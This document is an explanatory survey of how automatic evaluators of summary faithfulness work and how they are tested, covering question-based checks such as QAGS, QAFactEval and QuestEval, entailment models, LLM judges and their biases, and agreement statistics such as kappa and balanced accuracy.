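# Question-answering checks and model judges for faithfulness, and the biases of the models that do the judging

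## What faithfulness means and how an evaluator of it is tested

A text is faithful to a source when the source supports every statement in the text. Faithfulness matters wherever a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, works from supplied material, such as a news article to summarise, a company's manuals or a meeting transcript. Readers have usually not read the source, so they cannot tell where the model changed a figure or added a detail. Checking each text by hand would take most of the time the model saved.

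Researchers have built automatic evaluators, programs that score a text for faithfulness to its source. Some answer the same questions using the text and then the source, and compare the answers. Others give both to a language model and ask it to judge whether the text is faithful. Both methods miss some errors, often small ones such as a wrong date, and the judging models have biases.

### Faithful and true

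A text is faithful if it matches its source, and factual if it is true about the world. A text can be one without the other. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bridge opened in 1936, when it really opened in 1937. A summary that gives 1936 is faithful to the article but false. If the model learned the right date in training and gives 1937 instead, the summary is true but unfaithful, and it misleads anyone who wants to know what the newspaper printed.

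Researchers disagree about whether a text may add true information that its source doesn't contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defended such additions when they improve a summary, much as a sports report is better when its writer knows the game. *TRUE* (2022), which compares twelve evaluators, counts only the supplied source, on the grounds that truth about "the real world" depends on what the person checking knows and believes, so a task confined to the source is better defined. The terms also vary in meaning. *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, while *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" to mean that a model's written-out reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer.

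Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally distinguish unfaithful from factually wrong answers to quiz-like questions. Let R be the reference answer and c a claim in the model's answer, and write R ⊨ c when R gives sufficient evidence for c. The answer is unfaithful if R ⊨ c fails for even one claim. It is factually wrong only if R contradicts some claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or if some specific claim, such as a name or a date, is untrue. A correct answer with nothing added passes both tests, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail attached, fails both. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks is unfaithful but not factually wrong. The scheme assumes the reference is right, so it would mark the bridge's true opening date as a factual error.

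### Contradictions and additions

An unfaithful statement either contradicts the source or adds something that the source does not mention. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with an article about a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. In the faulty summary, a powerful earthquake strikes central Italy, killing at least seven people and injuring more than 100. The word "central" contradicts the article. The survey classifies the casualties as an addition, but the article mentions that there were no immediate reports of injuries, so another reader might well call them a contradiction too.

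Many papers call contradictions "intrinsic" errors and additions "extrinsic" ones. Maynez and colleagues, who introduced the terms, defined them slightly differently, by where the wrong material comes from. In one of their examples, a summary describes Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". They class this error as intrinsic because it mixes up people and offices that appear in the article, even though the article does not explicitly contradict it.

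Additions are hard for an automatic evaluator to judge because some of them are true, and a judge that learned the fact in training may let it pass. This was a minor problem in the 2020 data because over 90% of the additions were false. Maynez and colleagues found unfaithful material in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries in that data, and most of it was additions. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 6% of sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful. The two figures count different units on different articles, but the gap is wide enough to show that models have improved a great deal. This improvement makes evaluators harder to test, since most of the text they now check is faithful.

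### Why counting shared words fails

For years the standard score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and short word sequences that the summary shares with one written by a person. Huang and colleagues show its weakness with two sentences, "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". The second contains all six words of the first and adds only "not", which reverses the meaning. Yet on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which combines the share of each sentence that the other covers, the overlap is 0.92 for single words and 0.73 for pairs of neighbouring words.

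The same thing happens with real summaries. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a system misidentified the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and as the new mayor of London. Its sentence scored 45.7 out of 100 for words shared with the human-written summary, while a sentence that got the story right scored 66.7. The human-written summary was itself unfaithful in the strict sense, because it contained the year 2016, which is not in the article.

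Later evaluators are meant to compare meaning. An entailment model predicts whether one passage supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. A question-based check, such as QAGS from 2020, generates questions about a text, answers them from the source, and compares those answers with the text. A judge is a language model instructed to assess a text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this method "LLM-as-a-judge". Judging can be pointwise, where the model scores one text alone, or pairwise, where it chooses the better of two. Pairwise judging detects finer differences, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems.

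### Testing the evaluator

To test an evaluator, researchers collect texts with their sources, ask people to label each text for faithfulness, and compare the labels with the evaluator's output. *TRUE* converted the labels in eleven existing datasets to a yes or no for each text. Where three annotators had labelled a text, it usually used the majority vote. For one dataset, it counted a summary as faithful only if every expert had given the summary the highest score.

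Many older papers report a correlation, which measures how closely an evaluator's scores rise and fall with human scores on a scale from −1 to 1. They often average the scores for each summarising system first and then correlate the averages. *TRUE* objects that such a correlation reveals little about single texts. Mistakes on individual summaries can cancel out in an average, so an evaluator might rank ten systems correctly and still be a poor guide to whether a particular summary contains an error.

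**Area under the ROC curve.** Most evaluators output a score, and the user must choose a threshold below which a text counts as unfaithful. Each threshold gives a true positive rate (the share of unfaithful texts that the evaluator flags) and a false positive rate (the share of faithful texts that it flags). The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second for every threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful text gets a lower score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Users can compute the area without choosing a threshold, but they still need one to use the evaluator as a filter.

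Many judges answer only yes or no. For these, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad texts that the judge flags and the share of good texts that it passes. Guessing scores 50% however rare the bad texts are. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns safety violations rather than faithfulness, 83 of 1,000 responses were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses are good, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Two in three of A's alarms are false, so it is not the better tool for every purpose.

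Their argument for the measure rests on what happens when a judge compares models. If a model's true rate of bad texts is x, the judge will measure

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The measured gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), a quantity that rises and falls with balanced accuracy. For judge A the factor is 0.61, so a real difference of ten percentage points shows up as about six.

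**Cohen's kappa.** Raw agreement is the share of texts on which the evaluator and a human give the same label. When one label is rare, it can make an evaluator look better than it is. Suppose human annotators call six of 100 summaries unfaithful and the evaluator also flags six, but only one summary is flagged by both. Raw agreement is still 90%, although the evaluator missed five of the six summaries that the annotators called unfaithful.

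| | Human: faithful | Human: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: faithful | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Evaluator: unfaithful | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two agree on 90 texts out of 100. Had the evaluator dealt out its 94 passes and six flags at random, the expected agreement would still have been 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

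κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11.

On a set of 94 faithful and 6 unfaithful texts, an evaluator that passed every text would reach 94% raw agreement but a kappa of 0. If the set instead had 50 of each, an evaluator that failed five faithful texts and passed five unfaithful ones would reach only 90% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.80.

Current judges also show a gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on judging general answer quality. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions with human preferences, the highest kappa was 0.51, for a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out.

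Statisticians have argued for decades about whether kappa understates agreement when most items share one label. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report three raters of clinical trials who agreed 84% of the time with a kappa of 0.04. They recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88. AC1 seems a poor choice for faithfulness, because on the table above it comes to 0.89 for an evaluator that missed five errors out of six, and it rises to 0.94 for one that never flags anything. A better supplement to kappa is to report agreement on each label separately, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe for vets grading dogs' eyes in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Here that gives 95% for "faithful" and 17% for "unfaithful". Balanced accuracy,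 at 0.56, shows the evaluator's weakness almost as clearly.

### Uncertain labels

All these statistics treat the human labels as correct, but the labels are less reliable than their yes-or-no form suggests. Much of the problem comes from outside knowledge, because instructions to annotators often leave open how much of it a reader may use. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wears a green jacket in 1963 and collects his sixth in 1986. The summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket would see this as a paraphrase, while other readers would see it as an addition.

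Other sentences can be read in two ways. One summary in the same collection describes a chemical plant as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Annotators also sometimes miss the one passage in a long source that bears on a sentence. When errors are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly change the share of errors an evaluator appears to catch. If two of the five errors that the evaluator missed in the table were really faithful summaries, it would have caught one error in four instead of one in six.

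### Mistakes that lean one way

The formula for comparing models assumes that a judge errs at the same rates on every model's texts. A biased judge errs at different rates for different models, so it can rank the wrong model first. Most of the evidence on such biases comes from judgments of general quality and may not carry over to faithfulness.

Position bias is a preference that depends on the order in which the judge receives the texts. Swapping the texts exposes this bias, but asking the same question again in the same order does not. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly even though one position won roughly 69% and 63% of the time, respectively.

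Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text that its content does not justify.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. This is hard to measure because that text may in fact be better and because, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out, rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality is difficult.

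## QAGS and its successors: checking a summary by asking questions

If a summary is faithful, questions about its content should get the same answers from the summary as from the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis used this idea to build an evaluator called QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020). Other groups then changed parts of QAGS, and their results show which parts matter and which errors the design tends to miss.

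### How QAGS works

QAGS scores a summary in five steps.

1. A text-analysis tool picks out ten names and noun phrases in the summary. These are the expected answers.
2. For each phrase, a model trained on questions about CNN articles writes ten questions that the phrase should answer.
3. The program throws out duplicates, very short questions and any question that the answering model cannot answer from the summary. It keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
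4. The answering model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. It either copies a stretch of the text or reports that there is no answer.
5. The program scores how well the two answers match and averages over the questions.

In symbols, let X be the source and Y the summary. The ideal score would be

E<sub>Q∼p(Q|Y)</sub> [ D( p(A|Q,X), p(A|Q,Y) ) ],

where p(Q|Y) is the probability of a question given the summary, p(A|Q,X) and p(A|Q,Y) are the probabilities of an answer given the source or the summary, and D measures how similar the two are. No program can average over every possible question, so QAGS takes K = 20 probable ones and only the top answer to each:

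QAGS(X, Y) = (1/K) · Σ F1(aᵢ, bᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the answer to question i from the source, and bᵢ is the answer from the summary. Token F1 is twice the number of words that the two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. It is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers that share no words.

The paper illustrates this with a report of a rugby match between Leeds and Castleford. In the report, Joel Moon scores his first try of the season, the referee sends Ryan Hall to the sin-bin for the first time in his career, and Leeds extend their unbeaten run against Castleford to six matches. The summary says that Kevin Sinfield scored the try and that Hall was sent to "Leeds Rhino" instead of the sin-bin.

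| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | none | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | six matches | six matches | 1 |

The average is 1/3. The third question is faulty, since an unbeaten run can include draws and neither text states that Leeds won six times. It still scores 1 because QAGS compares the answers without checking the question's premise.

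Token F1 is also a crude way to compare names. In another of the paper's examples, an article about a knife attack names the attacker as Usman Khan, and the summary calls him Faisal Khan. The answers have two words each and share one, so F1 is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5, and the wrong name gets half credit. Correct answers can also score too low. Asked where some mummified birds were found, the model answered "ancient Egypt" from the summary and "six separate catacombs" from the article, which gives a score of 0 even though both answers are right.

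### How well QAGS matched human labels

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 one-sentence summaries from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles. Three annotators marked each sentence as faithful or not, and a summary's human score was the share of its sentences that the majority marked faithful. The annotators did not agree especially well. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement beyond chance but works for more than two people, was 0.51 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 for XSum.

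On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.545 with the human scores, against 0.297 for the best word-overlap measure. On XSum it reached only 0.175, against 0.132. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so QAGS accounted for about 30% of the variation in human scores on CNN/Daily Mail and 3% on XSum.

XSum is harder for several reasons. Its summaries paraphrase more freely. Each is a single sentence with few names, so many of the 20 questions are nearly identical. The human labels are also noisier, which limits how well any evaluator can match them. XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences of the BBC articles, and the rest of each article serves as the source, so a first name may appear only in the reference. The researchers therefore added the reference summary back to the article for both the annotators and QAGS, but the correlation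 was still low.

Asking more questions raised the correlation on the CNN/Daily Mail set from about 0.41 with five or ten questions to 0.545 with 20 and 0.579 with 50.

Better answering models did not help. The researchers tried three versions of BERT, an early language model, which scored 76, 82 and 84 on SQuAD 2.0, a standard test of answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. With these models, QAGS's correlations were 0.552, 0.545 and 0.514. The researchers took this as a sign that QAGS is robust. But with 235 summaries, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so the comparison could not have detected a modest benefit.

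A model that does well on SQuAD may also do poorly on news. The researchers checked 400 questions from the XSum set by hand and found that the model answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article, compared with 1.75% from the summary. Such frequent failures make small errors in a summary hard to detect. A wrong detail that affects one of 20 questions lowers the score by at most 0.05, but if the model fails on a third of the questions at random, the scores of perfectly faithful summaries will typically vary by about 0.1.

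QAGS did slightly better than entailment models at a simpler task, choosing which of two summary sentences was faithful. It was right on 72.1% of 373 pairs, about eight more pairs than the best entailment model, which was right on 70.0%.

### FEQA and Q²: comparing the answers

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) proposed nearly the same check at about the same time. FEQA also starts from names and noun phrases, but it takes the phrase in the summary as the correct answer, whereas QAGS has a model answer the question from the summary. The model that writes FEQA's questions was trained on pairs of statements and questions, such as "Sally was born in 1958" and "When was Sally born?". Turning one into the other is almost mechanical, so the researchers expected the model to work on many kinds of text.

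FEQA's scores had a correlation with the FEQA study's own human labels of 0.32 for CNN/Daily Mail sentences and 0.26 for XSum sentences. No other metric tested had a significant correlation on XSum. These figures are not comparable with those for QAGS, because the study scored single sentences and left out any that a system had copied from the article.

Durmus and colleagues also checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand. About 94% of the questions were sound, and the answering model behaved correctly on 78%. In 16% of the pairs, a correct answer got a lower token F1 score because of its wording, as with "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump". With "the" left out of the count, as is usual, that pair scores 0.5, the same as "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan", so no threshold on token F1 can accept the first pair and reject the second.

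*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by using an entailment model to compare the answers. It checks chatbots that answer from a supplied Wikipedia passage. Suppose the question is where the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed, the reply says "LA" and the passage says "Los Angeles". The entailment model receives the question with each answer attached and tests whether the passage's answer supports the reply's. Support scores 1, and a contradiction or a missing answer scores 0. If the model finds neither support nor contradiction, Q² uses token F1 instead.

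The researchers tested this on a set of replies, half of them unfaithful, and classified a reply as unfaithful if it scored 0.5 or less. Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, compared with 73.1% when it used only token F1 to compare answers. The entailment step reduced the share of faithful replies that Q² wrongly flagged from 45% to 32%, which outweighed a fall from 91% to 87% in the share of unfaithful replies it caught.

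Many of the remaining false alarms occur because the answering model finds no answer in the passage, which happened for 10% to 15% of the questions about faithful replies. Small talk also causes false alarms. One chatbot replied that purple was its favourite colour and lies between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?" with the answer "my favorite color", and lowered the reply's score when the passage gave a different answer. The program drops questions that contain "my" or have "I" or "you" as their subject, but this question had none of those words.

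### QuestEval: questions from the source as well

QAGS, FEQA and Q² cannot tell whether a summary leaves out something important, because all their questions come from the text under test. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions written from the source and answered from the summary. The final score combines two parts. Precision is the QAGS-style average of token F1 over the summary's questions. Recall is the average probability that the summary contains some answer to the source's questions, with more weight on questions that a second model considers important:

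QuestEval = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is a sensible measure of overall quality, but it mixes faithfulness with coverage. A short summary with no errors that covers little of the source might have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, which gives 0.46. A fuller summary with 0.6 on both gets 0.6, although two in five of its answers disagree with the source. Recall also ignores whether the summary's answer is right, as Scialom and colleagues acknowledge.

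In their own results, the full score correlated less with ratings of faithfulness than the summary-side questions alone did. On SummEval, a set of CNN/Daily Mail summaries with expert ratings, the correlations were 0.420 for the full score and 0.465 for the summary-side questions. On the XSum summaries from the QAGS test, they were 0.290 and 0.327. The summary-side questions, which are the precision half of the score, are therefore the better choice for checking only whether a summary is faithful.

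### QAFactEval: which parts matter

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the components of the design separately in *QAFactEval*. They found the best combination, then swapped out one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy on SummaC, a collection of six datasets of labelled summaries.

| Change to the best version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 77.5% |
| Ask only about names, not all noun phrases | 66.4% |
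| Use a smaller question writer trained on SQuAD | 67.0% |
| Use the least successful alternative answering model | 75.7% |
| Compare answers by token F1 | 71.7% |
| Stop giving 0 to questions the source cannot answer | 72.1% |
| Keep questions that the summary itself cannot answer | 73.8% |

Asking only about names worked badly because each summary contained only about three. The best question-generation model produced long, clumsy questions that repeated much of the summary's wording, such as "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", about a television pundit's complaint. The answering model produced "Townsend's call-up", which matched the summary. A more fluent model generated the question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", but the resulting answer, "he shouldn't have been in the squad", scored only 0.30.

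The choice of answering model again made little difference, but Fabbri and colleagues varied only the model that worded the answers. They used the same model throughout to decide whether a question had an answer at all, and that decision matters a great deal. In one of FEQA's examples, a summary says the world's oldest person died on March 5, 1898, which was her date of birth. A model that must always answer "When did she die?" may well pick that date because it is the only full date in the article, and the error then counts as a match.

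The model can also wrongly judge a question unanswerable. An article about the rock group Twisted Sister announced two shows, and the summary correctly said the band would perform them. The model judged "Who will perform two shows?" unanswerable, so the faithful sentence scored 0.

On SummaC's test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment model. A version that also used an entailment model, and learned from labelled examples how to weigh the two, reached 79.5%.

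### Comparison with entailment models

*TRUE* makes a broader comparison, using eleven datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims for fact-checking. Its overall averages cover only nine of them, because one entailment model had been trained on data from the other two. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5. The last column averages the scores of Q² and two entailment models.

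| Dataset | Q² | Best entailment model on average | Average of three evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the QAGS test | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.877 |
| XSum summaries from the QAGS test | 0.709 | 0.838 | 0.848 |
| Chatbot replies from the Q² test | 0.809 | 0.727 | 0.828 |
| Chatbot claims (DialFact) | 0.861 | 0.777 | 0.904 |
| Average over nine datasets | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.860 |

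Q² and the entailment model scored almost the same overall but did well on different texts. Entailment models test every sentence of a reply, so they tend to mark a remark such as "I've never heard of stamps" as unsupported, though no source could support it. Q² leaves many such remarks out of its check. On XSum, where summaries paraphrase freely, the entailment model scored much higher.

*TRUE* calls the two approaches complementary because averaging the three scores beat the best single evaluator by 0.045. In most of the cases that averaging corrected, only one of the three had been wrong. Averaging any three imperfect scores would probably produce some of this gain, but the differences between datasets suggest that the approaches also make different mistakes.

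QuestEval averaged only 0.714. The gap between it and Q² is weak evidence about which design is better, because the researchers rebuilt Q² on a model with 11 billion parameters but used the public version of QuestEval. Replacing a smaller version of one entailment model with an 11-billion-parameter version raised its score by 0.047.

The researchers also read 80 texts on which all three of the best evaluators had disagreed with the human label. The label was wrong in 35 of them. It was also wrong in 27 of 100 texts on which one or two of the three had disagreed with it, and in 10 of 100 texts chosen at random. Many of an evaluator's apparent errors are therefore cases in which it was right, and wrong labels will distort scores more as evaluators improve.

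### Errors that the questions miss

QAGS and its successors use questions whose answers are names and noun phrases, never verbs or the word "not". Those words appear only in the questions, so the check detects a wrong verb or "not" only if the answering model recognizes that the question does not fit the source.

The table shows four faulty summaries of an invented source, "Arden Foods sued Bellwood Dairy in March. The judge dismissed the case." The last column gives the likely answer from a model that finds the passage most similar to the question and copies a phrase of the kind the question asks for.

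| Faulty summary | Question | Expected answer | Correct answer from the source | Answer by word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden Foods sued Bellwood Dairy in May. | When did Arden Foods sue Bellwood Dairy? | May | March | March |
| The judge did not dismiss the case. | What did the judge not dismiss? | the case | none | the case |
| The judge postponed the case. | Who postponed the case? | the judge | none | the judge |
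| Bellwood Dairy sued Arden Foods. | Who sued Arden Foods? | Bellwood Dairy | none | Bellwood Dairy |

Even the careless model's answer reveals the wrong date. The other three errors score 1 unless the model reports that there is no answer, as models sometimes do. For example, a chatbot called coffee "very acidic" when its source said "slightly acidic". Q² generated the question "What is very acidic?", found no answer in the source, and correctly scored the reply 0.

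In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) measured how much the type of error matters. Annotators introduced one error into each summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article with the smallest possible edit, which gave 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. An evaluator succeeds on a pair if it scores the faulty version lower, and a tie counts as a failure. In the main part of the test, when the error misused material from the article, Q² succeeded on 75.0% of pairs with wrong names or other nouns but only 49.1% of those with wrong verbs. QAFactEval did better on both, with 91.4% and 79.3%. Its long questions may help because they repeat the verb, which lets the model detect that a question does not fit the article.

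The pattern did not hold in a second part, where annotators could make any error they liked. There, both evaluators did better on verbs than on nouns. The comparison covers only 17 verb errors and 28 noun errors, but some of the noun errors were subtle. For example, one annotator changed a "communal" elevator shaft to a "private" one, and only four of twelve evaluators lowered their scores.

Scoring the faulty summary in a pair lower is also easier than recognising a faulty summary on its own. In the main part of the test, QAFactEval scored the faulty version lower in 84% of pairs, yet its area under the ROC curve was 0.715. That was the best of the twelve evaluators but too low for a dependable filter. One small error changes the score less than ordinary differences between articles do.

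Averaging also hides small errors, because a text's average stays high if most of the questions about it get matching answers. In *TRUE*, 21 of 180 misjudged texts contained subtle errors that at least one of the best evaluators missed. One text described "philately" as a French word, but according to the source it is the English version of a French word. A stricter program could use the lowest score instead of the average, but a single bad question would then fail a faithful text.

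### Question-based checks with large language models

The correlations and accuracies above are for models from 2020 to 2022. The design is still used, but a single large language model can now write and answer the questions. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes one such check. The model writes each question with an answer key, then answers it twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The share of questions on which the summary's answer matches the key measures how reliable the evaluator is, and a perfect evaluator would score 1. The model often copied example questions from its instructions, even when they were unrelated to the summary, so the researchers used placeholders instead. Q² used a similar comparison between answers and keys to discard bad questions.

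*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to documents of up to about 27,000 words. A model writes four to ten questions about a summary, including "why" and "how" questions, whose answers are more than names. It then answers them from the document or replies that they are unanswerable. If sᵢ is the similarity between the two answers to question i, the faithfulness score is the average of sᵢ over all questions, with any sᵢ of 0.6 or less counted as 0. This cut-off removes the half marks that token F1 gave to the answer "Faisal Khan".

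The improvement over older checks is uneven. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the QAGS test, the best version had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.311 with human labels, against 0.173 for QuestEval. Kendall's tau usually comes out lower than the correlations given earlier. On the XSum summaries the figures were 0.203 and 0.182, a small gain for a model with 32 billion parameters. On long government reports, no version of the check had a significant correlation with human judgments of faithfulness. Comparing answers by their embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, mostly did worse than counting shared words. A likely reason is that embeddings place different answers such as "March" and "May" close together.

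Other current work doesn't use questions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses four checks that split a summary into short statements and test each whole statement, including its verb. The checks rely on outside knowledge rather than the source, so they measure factuality. Summaries written by people scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than those written by models.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the questions to repair summaries. When the two answers to a question disagree, the program gives the model the question and the document's answer and prompts it to correct the text. Among patent summaries that had scored below 0.73 for faithfulness, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.86. Much of that rise may not be real, because the same evaluator chose the summaries, supplied the corrections and scored the results, and summaries chosen for their low scores would tend to score higher on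 a second measurement even if nothing had changed. Across all summaries the gains were at most 7%, and on scientific papers the score fell by 6%. The method also assumes that the summary is wrong whenever the answers disagree. If the answering model has misread the document, the correction introduces an error into an accurate summary.

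## A test of whether question-based checks can locate errors

A low score indicates that a summary contains an error, but not where it is. Question-based checks seemed able to locate errors too, because each question concerns one phrase in the summary. If the source gives a different answer, or none, that phrase is presumably wrong. Several groups used failed questions to highlight or correct mistakes, and *LongSumEval* uses the same idea to repair summaries.

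Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2023), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested question-based checks on summaries in which annotators had marked the incorrect words. The checks located these errors less well than a program that only looks for each word in the article.

### The test

The researchers tested 300 summaries from the CLIFF dataset, half of CNN/Daily Mail articles and half of XSum articles, and 46 from GD21, all of XSum articles. They compared QAFactEval and the summary-side questions of QuestEval with two methods that don't use questions. DAE splits a sentence into grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and judges whether the source supports each one. Plain word matching marks a noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary as wrong if it does not appear in the article.

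On whole summaries, the question-based checks did better than the other two methods on GD21, about as well on CLIFF's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and worse on its XSum summaries. But they were worse than word matching at locating errors on all three sets.

The table shows how well each method found the wrong phrases. F1 combines the share of flagged phrases that are wrong with the share of wrong phrases that the method flags. The figures leave out any phrase whose questions either question-based check discarded, which favours those checks. QAFactEval discards the questions for about 30% of phrases, so it never tests those phrases.

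| Method | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/Daily Mail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

These scores are very low. Going by the share of wrong phrases in the full test sets, a program that flagged every phrase would score roughly 0.18, 0.04 and 0.44, almost as high as QuestEval's scores. The gap between QAFactEval and word matching was statistically significant on both CLIFF sets but not on the much smaller GD21.

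DAE had an advantage on XSum because its developers, Goyal and Durrett, had trained this version on human labels for other XSum summaries. Word matching used no such labels, and it did well partly because the summarising models of the time often added names and numbers that were not in the article. It would miss the error in "Bellwood Dairy sued Arden Foods" if the article said the reverse, so its lead would probably shrink on newer summaries with subtler errors.

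The labels are also uncertain. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIFF's annotators agreed on individual words with a kappa of only 0.35. When Cattan and colleagues had 74 of CLIFF's XSum summaries annotated again, the new annotators found errors in ten that CLIFF had marked as entirely faithful. On inspection, seven of the ten were unfaithful. Such labeling mistakes lower every method's score, but they may lower word matching's score least, because people who mark single words probably tend to pick words that are missing from the article.

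The test also left out errors outside names and noun phrases, which the question-based checks never examine. These made up between 24.5% and 28.9% of the wrong words. About a quarter of them were verbs, and slightly more were prepositions. In a GD21 summary about a flooded theme park, the unexamined words included "have caused", "forcing" and "to close". The true share is a little smaller, because 13% to 21% of the unexamined "words" were punctuation marks.

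### False details copied into questions

Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the failure to the way the checks write questions. In one example article, a collector describes an exhibition of 5,000 matchbox labels from a collection of 25,000. The summary reads, "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels." The article supports the claim that the speaker collects matchbox labels, but not that the collecting has gone on for 15 years.

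The check correctly marks "for the past 15 years" as wrong, because the question "Since when have I been collecting labels?" has no answer in the article. But it also marks the correct phrase "matchbox labels" as wrong. The question about that phrase, "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", contains the false detail, so it has no answer in the article either.

A better question writer might still have this problem. It might avoid the separate mistake of asking "What have they collected?" about a first-person summary. But "for 15 years" appears in the summary, and the question writer cannot detect that it is false.

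For the unfaithful XSum summaries from CLIFF, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions copied at least one addition, and another 6.0% copied only errors that misused material from the article. QuestEval's questions copied errors less often because they were shorter than QAFactEval's, which were roughly one and a half times as long.

The table shows how often questions about unfaithful summaries copied an error of either kind. It also shows the share of correct phrases that each check passed, first when the question had copied an addition and then when it had copied no error.

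| Check and dataset | Questions that copied an error | Correct phrases passed, addition copied | Correct phrases passed, no error copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, GD21 | 44.9% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| QuestEval, CLIFF CNN/Daily Mail | 26.4% | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| QuestEval, CLIFF XSum | 48.4% | 30.5% | 56.0% |
| QAFactEval, GD21 | 88.0% | 7.7% | 29.3% |
| QAFactEval, CLIFF CNN/Daily Mail | 45.3% | 65.4% | 92.8% |
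| QAFactEval, CLIFF XSum | 99.1% | 63.8% | 65.4% |

Both checks passed fewer correct phrases when the question had copied an addition, but copying cannot explain all their mistakes. On GD21, both checks wrongly flagged most correct phrases even when the question had copied nothing. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, where almost all questions had copied an addition, copying changed QAFactEval's result by less than two percentage points. QuestEval passed nearly all the correct phrases in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, so its F1 of 0.06 there probably comes mainly from missing wrong phrases, which copying does not explain.

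The comparison is also uncontrolled, because questions that copy no error come largely from faithful summaries, which may be easier to check for other reasons. A better controlled test would compare results for the same question with and without the false detail.

### Long and short questions

Copied errors do little harm to the score for a whole summary because they occur only in summaries that are already unfaithful. Marking a correct phrase wrong in such a summary lowers a score that should be low anyway, so QAFactEval's long questions can work well for scoring whole summaries but badly for locating errors.

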